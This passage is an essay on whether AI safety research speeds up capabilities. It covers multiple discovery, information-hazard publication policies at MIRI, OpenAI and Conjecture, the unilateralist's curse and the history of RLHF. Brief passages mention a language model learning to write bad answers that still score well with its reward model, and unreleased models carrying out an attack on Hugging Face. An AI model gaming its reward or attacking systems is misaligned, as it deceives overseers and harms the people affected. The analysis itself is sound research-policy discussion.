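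Work on the problems of today's models usually makes those models more useful. A model that confidently makes things up, for example, misleads its users and embarrasses the company that releases it. If safety researchers avoided everything with commercial value, they would have to leave most such problems to other people and work mainly on problems that haven't appeared yet.

Suppose a researcher must choose between two projects. The first removes 0.1 percentage points of risk and has no side effects. The second removes 1 point but brings AI forward by a month, which adds 0.1 points at the illustrative rate used earlier. A rule against side effects would forbid the second project, even though it removes 0.9 points on balance, nine times as much as the first.

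The argument also depends on safety research speeding up capabilities only slightly. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who did early work on human feedback, has written that "incidental capabilities progress from safety research is a small part of total progress". *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* quotes this remark and disputes it. The reasoning behind such a view is roughly that adding a tenth more capabilities researchers might speed up progress by only about 3%, because the newcomers would partly duplicate each other's work and much of progress depends on computing power. If a tenth of researchers work on safety instead, and give no thought to side effects, they should speed up progress by less than that, perhaps by under 1%, because they aren't trying to.

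If critically dangerous systems would otherwise be five years away, 1% of that time is about 18 days. At 0.1 points of risk per month, that adds 0.06 points. All the safety research in the world over those five years would need to remove only that much risk to offset its side effects. If each month were ten times as dangerous, it would need to remove 0.6 points, which still seems modest for a whole field.

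Safety research may also speed up later AI systems by less than it speeds up current ones. If a technique makes AI look as impressive this year as it would otherwise have looked next year, later systems might arrive only six months sooner instead of twelve. Companies still have to build data centres, raise money and train staff, and these take time however good the current product is.

All these percentages are guesses. They also describe an average, and side effects may be very uneven. Perhaps most safety papers speed up nothing and one technique in a hundred brings a major product forward by a year. An average of 18 days would far understate the effect of that one technique. Critics think training on human feedback was such a technique.

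A safety researcher at a lab has a salary, colleagues and perhaps shares in the company, all of which give her reasons to conclude that her project's benefits exceed its harms. This is the best argument for a strict rule against work that advances general capabilities. A researcher who follows such a rule can't talk herself into a harmful project, though she will miss some good ones. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* similarly argues that a merely plausible case for advancing capabilities isn't enough. But there are ways to counter bias without a ban, such as having people outside the lab check the researcher's assessment. Since even rough estimates put the side effects of ordinary safety work well below its likely benefits, a ban seems to give up too much useful work to guard against bias.

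One expert in the 80,000 Hours survey argues that some side effects are less harmful than they look, because aligning a language model makes it more useful but hardly improves its underlying understanding of the world, which many researchers see as a main source of the danger. The expert adds that people could use the more helpful model for safety research. If this is right, a month's gain in usefulness is less dangerous than a month's gain in understanding. This doesn't rebut Ellen's commercial argument, though, because the income from a useful model can pay for training one that understands more.

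### Building bigger models in order to study them

Some people at the labs have gone further and argued that safety researchers should help build more capable models because those are the ones worth studying. AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI* lists a version of this argument among those against slowing down. In that version, safety work may go best just before anyone builds a dangerous system, so the right strategy might be to get as close to dangerous AI as possible, then stop and do the safety work. Amodei reasoned similarly when he helped build larger language models at OpenAI.

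Someone can accept the case for tolerating side effects and still object to building bigger models for safety research. A researcher who builds a bigger model is trying to advance capabilities, so she will probably advance them much more than someone who does it by accident. She also gains less for safety than it appears. If other people will build a model of that size in two years anyway, waiting for it only delays her one experiment by two years, whereas refusing all work with side effects means never doing that work.

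One of the experts who opposed capabilities jobs gives a numerical example. Suppose that a safety problem takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and 10 years with one, and that humanity has five years after the first AGI before somebody causes a catastrophe. At a steady pace, researchers can do half the work in those five years, so they must do the other half beforehand, which takes ten years. If AGI arrives in nine years instead of ten, a twentieth of the problem is still unsolved when the five years end. In this example, hurrying towards AGI does harm even though having one to study doubles the speed of research.

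The example depends on its figures. If an AGI made safety research a hundred times faster, the years beforehand would matter much less. Many people at the labs hope for something like this, with AI systems doing most of the research. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay that strongly favours automating alignment research, points out that the amount of time the AI systems have would still matter.

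Another weakness of getting close and then stopping is that the strategy fails if nobody stops. Amodei's proposal of September 2026, which resembles the stopping part of the strategy, won only partial support from rival executives and none from President Trump. A researcher who helped bring AI to this point sooner, expecting a pause for safety work, was relying on an agreement that the companies and governments hadn't made.

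## The case that others would soon find the same ideas anyway

A reader of Remmelt Ellen's post objected that several competitors are close behind on most discoveries, and Anthropic's founders justified scaling up language models in much the same way. If this is right, a safety researcher who publishes an idea that also advances capabilities brings those advances forward by only a few weeks or months. The argument relies on multiple discovery, in which people or groups independently find the same thing at about the same time.

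### The evidence from the history of science

*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that more than one person made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed descriptions of a telephone within hours of each other. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention doesn't depend on any single inventor and becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, as the steamboat did once people had boats and steam engines.

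The sociologist Robert Merton went further in his 1961 paper *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*. The essay *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that only one person seems to have made. On this view, someone else would have made those discoveries if the first discoverer had not. One of Merton's supporting arguments is that scientists worry a great deal about being first, which they would have little reason to do if nobody else were likely to make the same discovery. The historian John Hedley Brooke counts this argument among the more plausible.

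Merton also pointed to Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century scientist. Many of Cavendish's discoveries were still unknown when he died, and other people later made them again. A safety researcher who keeps an idea to herself is in a similar position. Cavendish's silence didn't prevent the discoveries, but it may have delayed them, and for AI the length of the delay is what matters. Merton's thesis is that somebody else would have made each discovery eventually, but that can take decades. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1865, and botanists rediscovered them in 1900. Ogburn and Thomas count this as a multiple discovery, but delaying a dangerous AI capability by 35 years would be enormously valuable.

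Lists of famous cases also leave out the failures. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, admitted that we usually know who solved a problem but not how many others were working on it without success. A discovery that only one person made is weak evidence against his thesis, because once an idea is widely known, nobody has a reason to find it again. Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, describes a long-running disagreement about whether ideas come mainly from individual creativity or are "in the air" for anyone with the right background. Settling it would require systematic counts of how often and how soon people repeat a discovery.

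Merton himself thought that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody had identified well. He wrote that we don't know how many scientists, of what ability, must work on a problem to make a solution likely within a given time. He warned that if funders cut the number of scientists too far, the discovery might no longer be inevitable, at least for a while.

### How long the wait would be

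A simple model shows how much the numbers matter. Suppose that n groups could find an idea and that each finds it at a rate of r a year, whatever the others do. A rate of 0.1 means a chance of slightly under one in ten in any given year. The chance that one group still hasn't found the idea after t years is e^(−rt), so the chance that none of them has is e^(−nrt). The average wait is then:

expected wait = 1 / (n × r)

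| Groups looking | Rate per group, per year | Expected wait | Chance that nobody finds it within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 6 months | 14% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 5 years | 82% |
| 20 | 0.5 | about 5 weeks | under 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 year | 37% |

For a researcher deciding whether to publish an idea, this wait is the counterfactual acceleration. At the illustrative rate of 0.1 percentage points of risk per month, publishing adds 0.6 points if 20 groups are looking and 6 points if only two are. A technique that removes 0.3 points of risk wouldn't offset either increase. With r at 0.1, 40 groups would have to be looking for the wait to fall to three months, the break-even point.

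A researcher who starts work on a problem speeds up its solution much less than one who publishes a solution she has already found, because the newcomer may not be the first to solve it. Joining 20 other groups shortens the expected wait by about nine days, while joining only two shortens it by 20 months. The argument from multiple discovery is therefore a good defence for choosing a crowded research topic, but a weaker one for publishing a result that someone has already found.

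Uncertainty about the number of rivals makes the expected wait longer. Suppose she thinks 20 other groups and two other groups are equally likely. Her expected wait is the average of six months and five years, which is two years and nine months. If she instead averages the number of groups, she gets 11 groups and a wait of only 11 months. So even a reasonable guess of about ten other groups can lead her to badly underestimate the delay.

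Nonlinear, an organisation that helps start projects meant to benefit the long-term future, published a summary of writing on information hazards that suggests how to estimate a piece of information's "counterfactual rarity", meaning how few other people have learned it or soon will. This depends on how much specialist knowledge the idea takes, how counterintuitive it is, and what people stand to gain by finding it. One rule of thumb in the summary is that an idea which took an outsider a day is probably obvious to experts. But a commenter on the summary points out that the experts may have had the idea and agreed not to publicise it. If half of the groups that find an idea keep it secret, the expected wait until one of them publishes it doubles. AI companies often have commercial reasons for secrecy, although a lab that keeps an idea secret can still use it.

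The model also treats the groups as independent, but frontier labs read the same papers, hire each other's staff and wait for the same new chips. If an idea needs a chip that doesn't exist yet, 20 groups are no more likely to find it than two. Once the chip goes on sale, they may all find it within weeks. Some of the near-simultaneous discoveries in Ogburn and Thomas's list may also have been responses to the same new opportunity. A lab that finds such an idea soon after the chip appears probably has rivals that are close to finding it too.

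### When disclosure shortens the wait

The most serious problem with the model is that it holds r fixed whatever the researcher does. If she tells other people that something is possible, they are more likely to find out how to do it. Suppose a safety team reports a new capability without explaining how to produce it, and each of 20 other groups goes from a rate of 0.1 to 0.5. The first of them to succeed now needs about five weeks instead of six months. The report saved the rivals almost five months, but someone who sees the first one succeed five weeks after the report might conclude that they were only five weeks behind.

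The model's assumption of independence fails in the cases where information hazards matter. A report may also increase the number of groups by drawing attention to a neglected possibility. If two groups, each with a discovery rate of 0.1 per year, become 20 groups with a rate of 0.5 each, the expected wait falls from five years to five weeks. Nonlinear gives the example of Tylenol capsule poisonings, which had long been feasible but started happening all at once after publicity.

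A defender of publication can argue that disclosure speeds up an idea's discovery by, at most, the time others would have taken to find it anyway. If 20 groups would have found the idea in six months, even complete instructions save them only six months. This is a fair point, and disclosure does little to speed up the discovery of ideas that many capable groups are already close to. But the defender has to estimate the wait from what the groups were doing before the disclosure. The argument is also weakest for the kind of idea that worried Ellen, one that nobody else is close to finding.

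A lab's announcement may speed up progress even when someone else has already published the idea. Merton observed that published discoveries often go unnoticed until someone makes them again, and that a discovery made several times independently is more likely to be noticed. He used this to argue that repeated discoveries aren't superfluous. The same reasoning applies to unwelcome discoveries. A method in an obscure paper might have little effect for years, but competitors would read about it closely if it came from OpenAI.

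### Small delays and shared rules

If the idea would have come out five weeks later anyway, publishing it now does little harm only if each week adds very little risk. At 0.1 percentage points of risk per month, publishing now adds a little over 0.1 points, or about one chance in a thousand of a catastrophe. That is a lot of risk to add for one paper, unless the paper also does some good for safety.

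Small accelerations can also add up. If 50 researchers each shorten a different necessary step by a week, and no step can start before the previous one is finished, the final system arrives almost a year sooner. If the steps happen in parallel, it may arrive only a week sooner.

The effect of stopping also depends on how many groups follow the same rule. Suppose that 20 groups are looking for a capability, each with a 0.1 rate of discovery per year. If one group stops, the expected wait grows by about ten days, so each group can reasonably say that stopping would hardly matter. If 18 groups stop, the expected wait grows from six months to five years. That is an average delay of three months for each group that stopped, about nine times the delay from one group stopping alone.

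Ellen's case for looking beyond individual careers relies on the same effect. He compares joint refusal to a protest, which works better when more people turn up. But by the same calculation, the delay is long only if most of the capable groups stop. If ten safety-minded groups stop and ten commercial ones carry on, the expected wait grows only from six months to a year. If the commercial groups are also faster, the wait grows by less. A shared rule is therefore much more effective if it covers the main competitors.

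### Getting ahead of a careless discoverer

Some people go further and argue that if a dangerous idea will come out soon anyway, it may be better for a careful person to publish it first, with warnings, than to leave it to someone who doesn't care about the risks. Nonlinear's summary includes this argument and quotes a reply from Gregory Lewis, who works on biological risks.

Lewis grants that getting ahead of a reckless discloser has some benefits. But if a person would otherwise prefer the information to stay private, he thinks delaying wide disclosure for as long as possible usually matters more. He makes an exception for the rare cases where the person knows that disclosure is imminent, not just possible. He also points out that revealing a secret later is much easier than making public information secret again.

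The model supports his argument when few groups are looking for the idea. If two other groups would each find it at a rate of 0.1 a year, the chance that either does so in the next month is under 2%, so a researcher who waits a month will almost certainly still be able to choose whether to reveal it. With 20 groups the chance is about 15%, and waiting is riskier. While she waits, she can warn the few people able to prepare a defence.

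Lewis adds that the people who might misuse information differ in ability. An expert team might easily rediscover a dangerous method, while an ordinary criminal would never think of it but could copy it from a published paper. The argument that others would find it anyway can therefore hold for the experts without holding for the criminal.

His argument is probably weaker for AI capabilities with obvious commercial value than for methods of causing a pandemic, because well-funded competitors are constantly looking for such capabilities. So a lab that expects a rival to announce the same thing soon will more often be right. But it should have some evidence of this, such as a rival's recent papers or demonstrations, before publishing something it would rather keep private. Multiple discovery is common, but that doesn't show that any particular disclosure is imminent.

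### Whether safety ideas are just as replaceable

If others would soon find the same ideas anyway, lab research adds less to safety as well as to capabilities. Defenders of lab research can reply that fewer people look for safety ideas, so others would take longer to find them.

Suppose that a project produces one capability idea and one safety idea. Twenty other groups are looking for the capability idea and two for the safety idea, and each group makes discoveries at a rate of 0.1 per year. On average, the project brings the capability idea forward by six months and the safety idea by five years. Merton's warning about cutting the number of researchers supports this reasoning, because discoveries are less certain when few people are trying to make them.

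The safety gain still has to be reduced to account for the chance that someone else would have found the idea in time. If critically dangerous systems are four years away, there is a 45% chance that neither of the two groups will have found it by then. A technique that removes 0.3 points of risk therefore has an expected value of about 0.13 points. If 20 groups were looking for it, its expected value would be close to zero.

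A more serious limit is that the reply works only when the capability idea and the safety idea are separate, and in much of the disputed research they are the same idea. Whoever found that idea next would have advanced both safety and capabilities, so both effects would have been delayed by the same amount. The reply is most convincing for safety ideas with no commercial use, but critics have less reason to object to those.

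### Replacing a person and replacing an idea

People also use replaceability to defend taking a job at a lab. A commenter on Ellen's post argued that if a safety-minded person turns down a safety job, someone less skilled and less motivated towards safety will take it. The same commenter defended capabilities jobs by saying that somebody else would do the work "just about as well". The commenter therefore assumes that replacements would be worse in safety jobs, which do good, than in capabilities jobs, which do harm. That could be true if skilled capabilities researchers are much easier to find than skilled safety researchers, but the commenter gives no evidence that they are.

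Ellen was not troubled that a lab might hire a worse substitute, and wrote that he would rather see less talented people join the labs. This makes sense if most lab work is harmful, as he believes, because weaker staff would do less of it. But if safety research at the labs is useful, having less talented people do it is a loss.

Whether a lab could replace a researcher is a different question from whether other people would find her ideas. Suppose a lab asks its safety team to build a tool that no other lab would build for five years. If several applicants could have done the work, the person hired accelerated very little, but the lab's decision to build the tool brought it forward by five years. Conversely, a lab may be unable to replace a talented researcher even though several rivals are about to solve the problem she is working on.

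Exceptional researchers can also shorten the wait for a discovery. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* treats a scientific genius as equivalent to a considerable number of less talented scientists. In the model, a researcher worth ten ordinary groups would have a rate of 1. If she joined 20 ordinary groups, the expected wait would fall from six months to four, whereas one more ordinary group would shorten it by nine days. In Merton's theory, discoveries depend less on any one person, but a few people can still bring them forward considerably.

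A researcher deciding whether to publish a discovery needs to know how soon another group would make it independently, and how much her paper would speed them up. It no longer matters who else could have had her job, because the discovery has already been made.

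## The case for deciding project by project, and the publication rules tried

Some researchers think that whether safety research does net harm depends on the project and on who learns of the results. A method that makes models admit uncertainty may mostly help safety, while one that makes training cheaper may mostly help capabilities, even if the same team invented both. Ten safety researchers who learn of a finding in private may use it without helping any rival, whereas a conference paper is something rivals can read too. People who hold this view therefore need a way to choose projects and a way to decide who sees the results.

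### Measuring safety against capabilities

Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety researchers to choose projects that make differential progress, which means improving safety relative to capabilities, regardless of how fast either advances. Many safety scores rise as models become more capable, so a safety team that only builds a more capable model and reports its higher score has not made differential progress.

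In their test, a researcher first measures how much her method improves the safety score it targets. She then measures how it changes scores for general ability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, or points earned in Atari games. A method clearly passes if it raises the safety score and leaves general ability unchanged.

Their example of truthfulness shows why the second step is needed. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 70 right, and gives 90% confidence for every answer. A team that raises its score to 80 has improved accuracy, which is a capability. A team that lowers the model's stated confidence to 70% has improved calibration without adding to its knowledge. A third team might improve honesty by training the model not to assert things it internally represents as false, which also teaches it no new facts. All three teams could claim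 to have made the model more truthful, but only the work on calibration and honesty would pass the test.

The test does not account for commercial effects. A well-calibrated model may be easier to sell, so Remmelt Ellen's commercial argument could still apply to a method that passes. A supporter of the test can reply that making a model easier to sell speeds up AI much less than working on capabilities directly. That is plausible for most safety work, but critics deny that it holds for training on human feedback.

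A project can also improve the balance between safety and capabilities and still add risk. Suppose the average safety project removes 0.1 percentage points of risk and brings AI forward by six months. Another project removes three times as much risk, 0.3 points, for the same six months. But at the illustrative rate of 0.1 points per month, bringing AI forward by six months adds 0.6 points, so even this project increases risk by 0.3 points overall. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that more cautious researchers avoid general capability gains altogether. That would rule out such projects, along with others whose benefits far exceed their side effects.

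Hendrycks and Mazeika also reject two excuses for ignoring the test. Some researchers say they must advance capabilities to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that plenty of neglected problems don't require this, and that safety researchers can study stronger models after others build them. Other teams say they must get ahead of the competition because their motives are the purest. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that any team could reliably keep a large lead, and think the resources might do more good in safety research.

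### When to publish interpretability work

In 2023 the safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan asked whether people should publish mechanistic interpretability research, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a model. They concluded that the decision depends on how much a finding advances alignment compared with how much others could use it to advance capabilities. They said researchers should publish a finding widely if it has little potential to advance capabilities, but should first show it only to a few trusted people and organisations if it has a lot.

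Hobbhahn and Chan thought that interpretability had produced very few capability gains so far, but didn't find this very reassuring. Better tools probably help safety and capabilities in rough proportion, so the lack of capability gains might only mean that the tools were still too weak to help much with either. They also expected a few decisions to matter far more than the rest, so a team that has published five minor results without causing harm has learned little about whether to publish a major one.

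Authors don't fully control who reads their work, either. A post on a specialist forum normally has few readers, most of whom care about safety. But Neel Nanda's work on how small networks suddenly learn to generalise spread widely among academics after his Twitter thread about it went viral.

The main difficulty is that researchers have to estimate a finding's potential before anyone has tried to use it. Nanda, whom Hobbhahn and Chan consulted, proposed asking only whether the result would directly help a capabilities researcher, other than by improving people's understanding of models. He thought that trying to track less direct effects would mostly paralyse people, and that newcomers worry about this far too much. He also thought the choice of research matters more than the choice to publish, because work that would do direct harm if published is probably not worth doing. Stephen Casper,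 whom Hobbhahn and Chan also consulted, largely agreed. He added that people who do risky work should have no stake in any windfall from it, a condition that a lab employee with shares in the company doesn't meet.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that works on AI alignment, argued in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* that some interpretability research should eventually be kept private. He supports interpretability, and he guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But he expected that before researchers understood models well enough to make a real difference to safety, they would find serious capability improvements. He thought they would need to start working in private before that happened. He suggested a network across several organisations, whose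 members would share findings freely within it and promise not to use them to advance capabilities.

Soares conceded that closure slows research and would hinder a field that needs to grow. He also thought it much more important to keep direct capabilities research private than to close interpretability. His rule requires researchers to notice when their work is about to become dangerous, but the uses of an insight may become clear only years after its publication.

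One reader replied that people underestimate the harm secrecy does because they think of interpretability as a search for insights, when much of it is building tools. Tools improve because thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix small faults. The reader would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone could look inside their models fairly easily five years later. At the illustrative rate, those six months add 0.6 points of risk, so the tools would have to remove more than that. They might do so if developers used them to find and fix dangerous behavior.

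Insights and tools may call for different publication decisions. If a researcher discovers that a common type of model wastes half its computing power, a rival can use the discovery the day he reads it, and having more readers won't improve it. A program for inspecting models does improve as more people use it, so the researcher has more reason to publish the program than the discovery, even though both are interpretability work.

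### Three organisations' rules

MIRI had already announced in November 2018 that it would keep most of its results inside the institute unless its staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular benefit for safety. Most research institutions instead require a reason to keep a result secret. Two years later MIRI's leaders said the research programme behind the rule had largely failed, and the institute later turned mainly to policy and public communication. Since outsiders never saw most of the work, they can't tell whether secrecy delayed anything dangerous or only hid ideas that led nowhere.

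In February 2019, OpenAI published a paper about its language model GPT-2 but released only the smallest of the model's four versions, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) recount in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Its staff decided on each release after studying how people had used the previous version.

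By November, outsiders had built their own versions. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University, announced a replication of the largest model, and the team put its weights online for anyone to use. Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI's Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2* put the cloud computing cost at about $50,000. The students wanted to show that such work didn't require a rich, elite lab, and to help others prepare for what came next. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that obscurity no longer offered security, because OpenAI had already described the model and motivated people could reproduce it.

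OpenAI found minimal evidence that GPT-2 had been misused. People on public forums did discuss how to misuse it, but they showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI attributed their interest to the media attention that followed its own announcement, so the warning itself seems to have created a small attention hazard.

It is unclear whether the delay helped. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, the feared harms never materialised, probably in part because alternatives were already available. The delay may have given people time to adapt, or the model may never have been very dangerous. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, later warned of the problem with using "imagined future risks" to justify present policy (quoted in Willison, 2024). Staged release didn't catch on, and companies mostly added safeguards and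 then released their models. Staged release can also fail quickly. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service, but somebody leaked the weights 12 days later.

Leahy went on to lead Conjecture, an alignment company in London, which adopted an internal policy on information hazards in 2022 and made it public. The policy covers anything that could speed up the arrival of AGI, such as code or theories that help train networks faster. It even bars staff from revealing that the company is interested in a published technique for faster training, because this could draw attention to the technique.

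Conjecture classifies every project as secret, private or public. A secret project has a written list of the people who know about it, and a private one is open to named groups, which may include other organisations. Any new project that could conceivably advance capabilities should start as secret. Staff can publish material from a private project only if all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree. A coordinator, initially Leahy, has access to every project and settles doubtful cases. The company dismisses anyone who leaks on purpose, including its leaders.

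Conjecture keeps the lists short because larger groups are more likely to leak. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all of them keep it is 0.95^30, or 21%. At 99% each, the chance is 74%. If only five people know the secret, the chance is 77% at 95% each.

Conjecture acknowledged that the policy has drawbacks. It wrote that nearly all ideas are "brain food" rather than solutions, so they are valuable only if shared. It also expected secrecy to be emotionally taxing, and warned that stressed or isolated employees are more likely to leak. The company planned to review the policy every quarter, but outsiders can't easily judge how well it worked because they wouldn't see the ideas it kept secret.

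### Withholding a model and withholding a finding

Withholding a model mainly prevents misuse, while withholding a finding, such as a better way to train models, mainly slows down rivals. OpenAI held back GPT-2 but published its findings, which allowed students to build a copy. A lab does the opposite when it sells access to a model without explaining how it trained the model. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, reports that Anthropic said in 2023 that it rarely published capabilities work, to avoid speeding up AI progress.

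The best-known restrictions of 2026 concern models. In April, Anthropic gave a preview of its Mythos model only to selected technology and cybersecurity companies because the model could find and exploit security flaws, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI planned a broad release of its Astra model in September but initially limited the most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). In both cases the company itself chose who got access.

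Anthropic went further with a model it calls Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company described a noticeable improvement on many internal tasks but had no plans to release the model. Rivals therefore learned that Anthropic had a better model, but not how it was made. Anthropic's staff also use Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data, so it can help them build the next model even if it is never released.

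By November, some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to withhold much more. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Madison Mills, Axios, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. People at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. These accounts are anonymous and describe what employees believe rather than measure the danger, but they come from many people.

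Keeping those models internal would leave two problems. First, a model can be dangerous while it is still inside the company. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face. Second, news of what the models can do would still get out. An Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, that he had produced with an unreleased version of Claude. Rivals could learn from this what was possible without using the model. OpenAI also gave rivals information without giving them a model when it published its perplexity figures that month.

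None of these restrictions on models addresses Ellen's worry that ideas pass from a lab's safety team to its capabilities team. A need-to-know rule like Conjecture's could prevent this, but a frontier lab would have to hide some of its safety team's work from the engineers who train its models.

### What silence costs

When researchers keep results private, they repeat each other's work and lose track of who is close to a discovery. Solaiman and colleagues admit that before announcing GPT-2, OpenAI didn't know whether or how soon other labs would publish similar models, and that afterwards it was largely unable to find out how far replication efforts had got. A lab needs this information to estimate how much difference withholding a result would make. Solaiman and colleagues recommended that labs set up better ways to communicate with each other.

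Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. A lab that relies on a faulty method for detecting deception may release a model it would otherwise have held back. Giving selected outsiders access is only a partial remedy if the lab controls what they publish. OpenAI's standard agreement for GPT-2 required partners to submit papers 30 days before publication and get its written approval, which it could refuse only on safety grounds. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access, so that auditors wouldn't fear losing access after an unflattering report.

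Withholding results slows a small field more than a large one. Suppose there are five safety teams and 100 capabilities teams, and that publishing a result would save four teams of each kind three months of work. The safety teams would save 12 team-months, a fifth of the 60 they have in a year. The capabilities teams would also save 12 team-months, but that is 1% of their 1,200. The result would have to save 80 capabilities teams three months each to speed up their field by the same proportion. Some results could do that, such as a much cheaper way to train any model, but most interpretability papers probably couldn't.

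Sharing results within a small trusted network would recover some of these benefits, but it would leave out newcomers. If the experts of 2012 had kept deep learning to themselves, most of the people who have since advanced it would never have entered the field. Safety research needs newcomers too. A researcher who is too secretive may never realize it, because she can't see the work that others would have done with her results.

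Wasil and colleagues recommend that labs put publication decisions to a review board from their safety and security teams, and keep sensitive findings in private, time-stamped archives. A time stamp could let a researcher prove later that she was first, which would remove one of her reasons to publish immediately. But it wouldn't help other teams repeating her work in the meantime.

### When one group can decide for everyone

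Even if every group weighs the harms and benefits carefully, one group can misjudge them and release a harmful finding. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016. It arises when any one of several groups can take an action that affects everyone. The group most likely to act is the one that most overestimates the benefits.

Suppose n labs know of a finding that would do net harm if published, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that publication would do good. If any lab can publish, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^n.

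| Labs that know the finding | Chance of publication if any lab can publish | Chance of publication if a majority must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 11 | 69% | 0.03% |

None of these labs is reckless, and each is right nine times out of ten. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's remedy is for each group to give weight to the others' judgement. A lab that wants to publish a finding its peers have withheld should consider that they may have seen a danger it missed. But it may not know that they have the finding, which is another reason for labs to talk to each other in confidence.

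Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem. If five people must all agree to publish a beneficial finding, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 41% chance that they suppress it. Conjecture's requirement that every project member agree carries this risk, which matters most for findings that a small safety field badly needs. A majority vote would make both kinds of mistake rarer.

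The figures in the table assume that labs make their mistakes independently. Labs under the same commercial pressures will often make the same mistake, so a majority vote would protect them less than the table suggests. Wasil and colleagues also apply the curse to building AI. Even if 90% of the groups trying to build AGI are very careful, the least careful 10% may be the most likely to scale up and deploy powerful models. Publishing a capability advance gives it to those groups too, and the careful majority can't outvote them on how to use it.

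## Evidence from training on human feedback

The critics' main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which safety researchers at OpenAI adapted to language models before the company used it to make ChatGPT. ChatGPT's success drew a lot of investment to AI. Paul Christiano, who led part of the early research, published a defence of that research in January 2023, which readers disputed in the comments. The exchange is unusually specific because both sides eventually estimated in weeks how much sooner powerful AI would arrive.

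### How the training works

People can often recognise a good answer even when they can't write down a rule for producing one. This is a problem for reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model to score higher, because no formula gives the right score for something like a tactful email. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets the score from a second model, trained to predict which answers people will prefer.

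Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI turned its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. They worked in three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to requests, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This is called supervised fine-tuning, and it used about 13,000 requests.
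2. For about 33,000 requests, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score.
3. The language model answered about 31,000 requests, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to score higher.

A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons between pairs, so the contractors produced a lot of data quickly. The reward model turns the scores of two answers, A and B, into a prediction of which one a person would prefer:

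probability that a person prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

The predicted chance that the contractor prefers A is 50% if the two scores are equal, 73% if A leads by one point and 88% if A leads by two. If A scored higher but the contractor preferred B, training raises B's score relative to A's to make the same mistake less likely.

The reward model only approximates what people like, so a language model trained heavily to maximize its score can learn to write bad answers that still score well. Ouyang and colleagues therefore penalized the model more the further it moved from its supervised version.

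### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

The idea of training on human feedback is older than the frontier labs. In a 2026 talk, Nathan Lambert, who trains openly released language models, traced it to a 2008 system in which people scored an agent's actions (*An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) acknowledged a long line of earlier work and presented its contribution as making the idea work with modern neural networks.

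The researchers came from OpenAI and DeepMind and included Dario Amodei. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which was better. With about an hour of a person's time, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, although nobody knew how to write a formula for a good one. Their motive was partly safety. A system that pursues a badly chosen formula may earn a high reward without doing what anyone wanted, and learning from people's judgements was meant to help avoid that.

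Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, recalls that moving to language took longer than he expected and that a prototype in mid-2017 didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI that year and built a larger team, which finished its first project on language models in 2019. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over and the team improved the method until it seemed ready for products. Some team members then started applying it to products, which led to InstructGPT.

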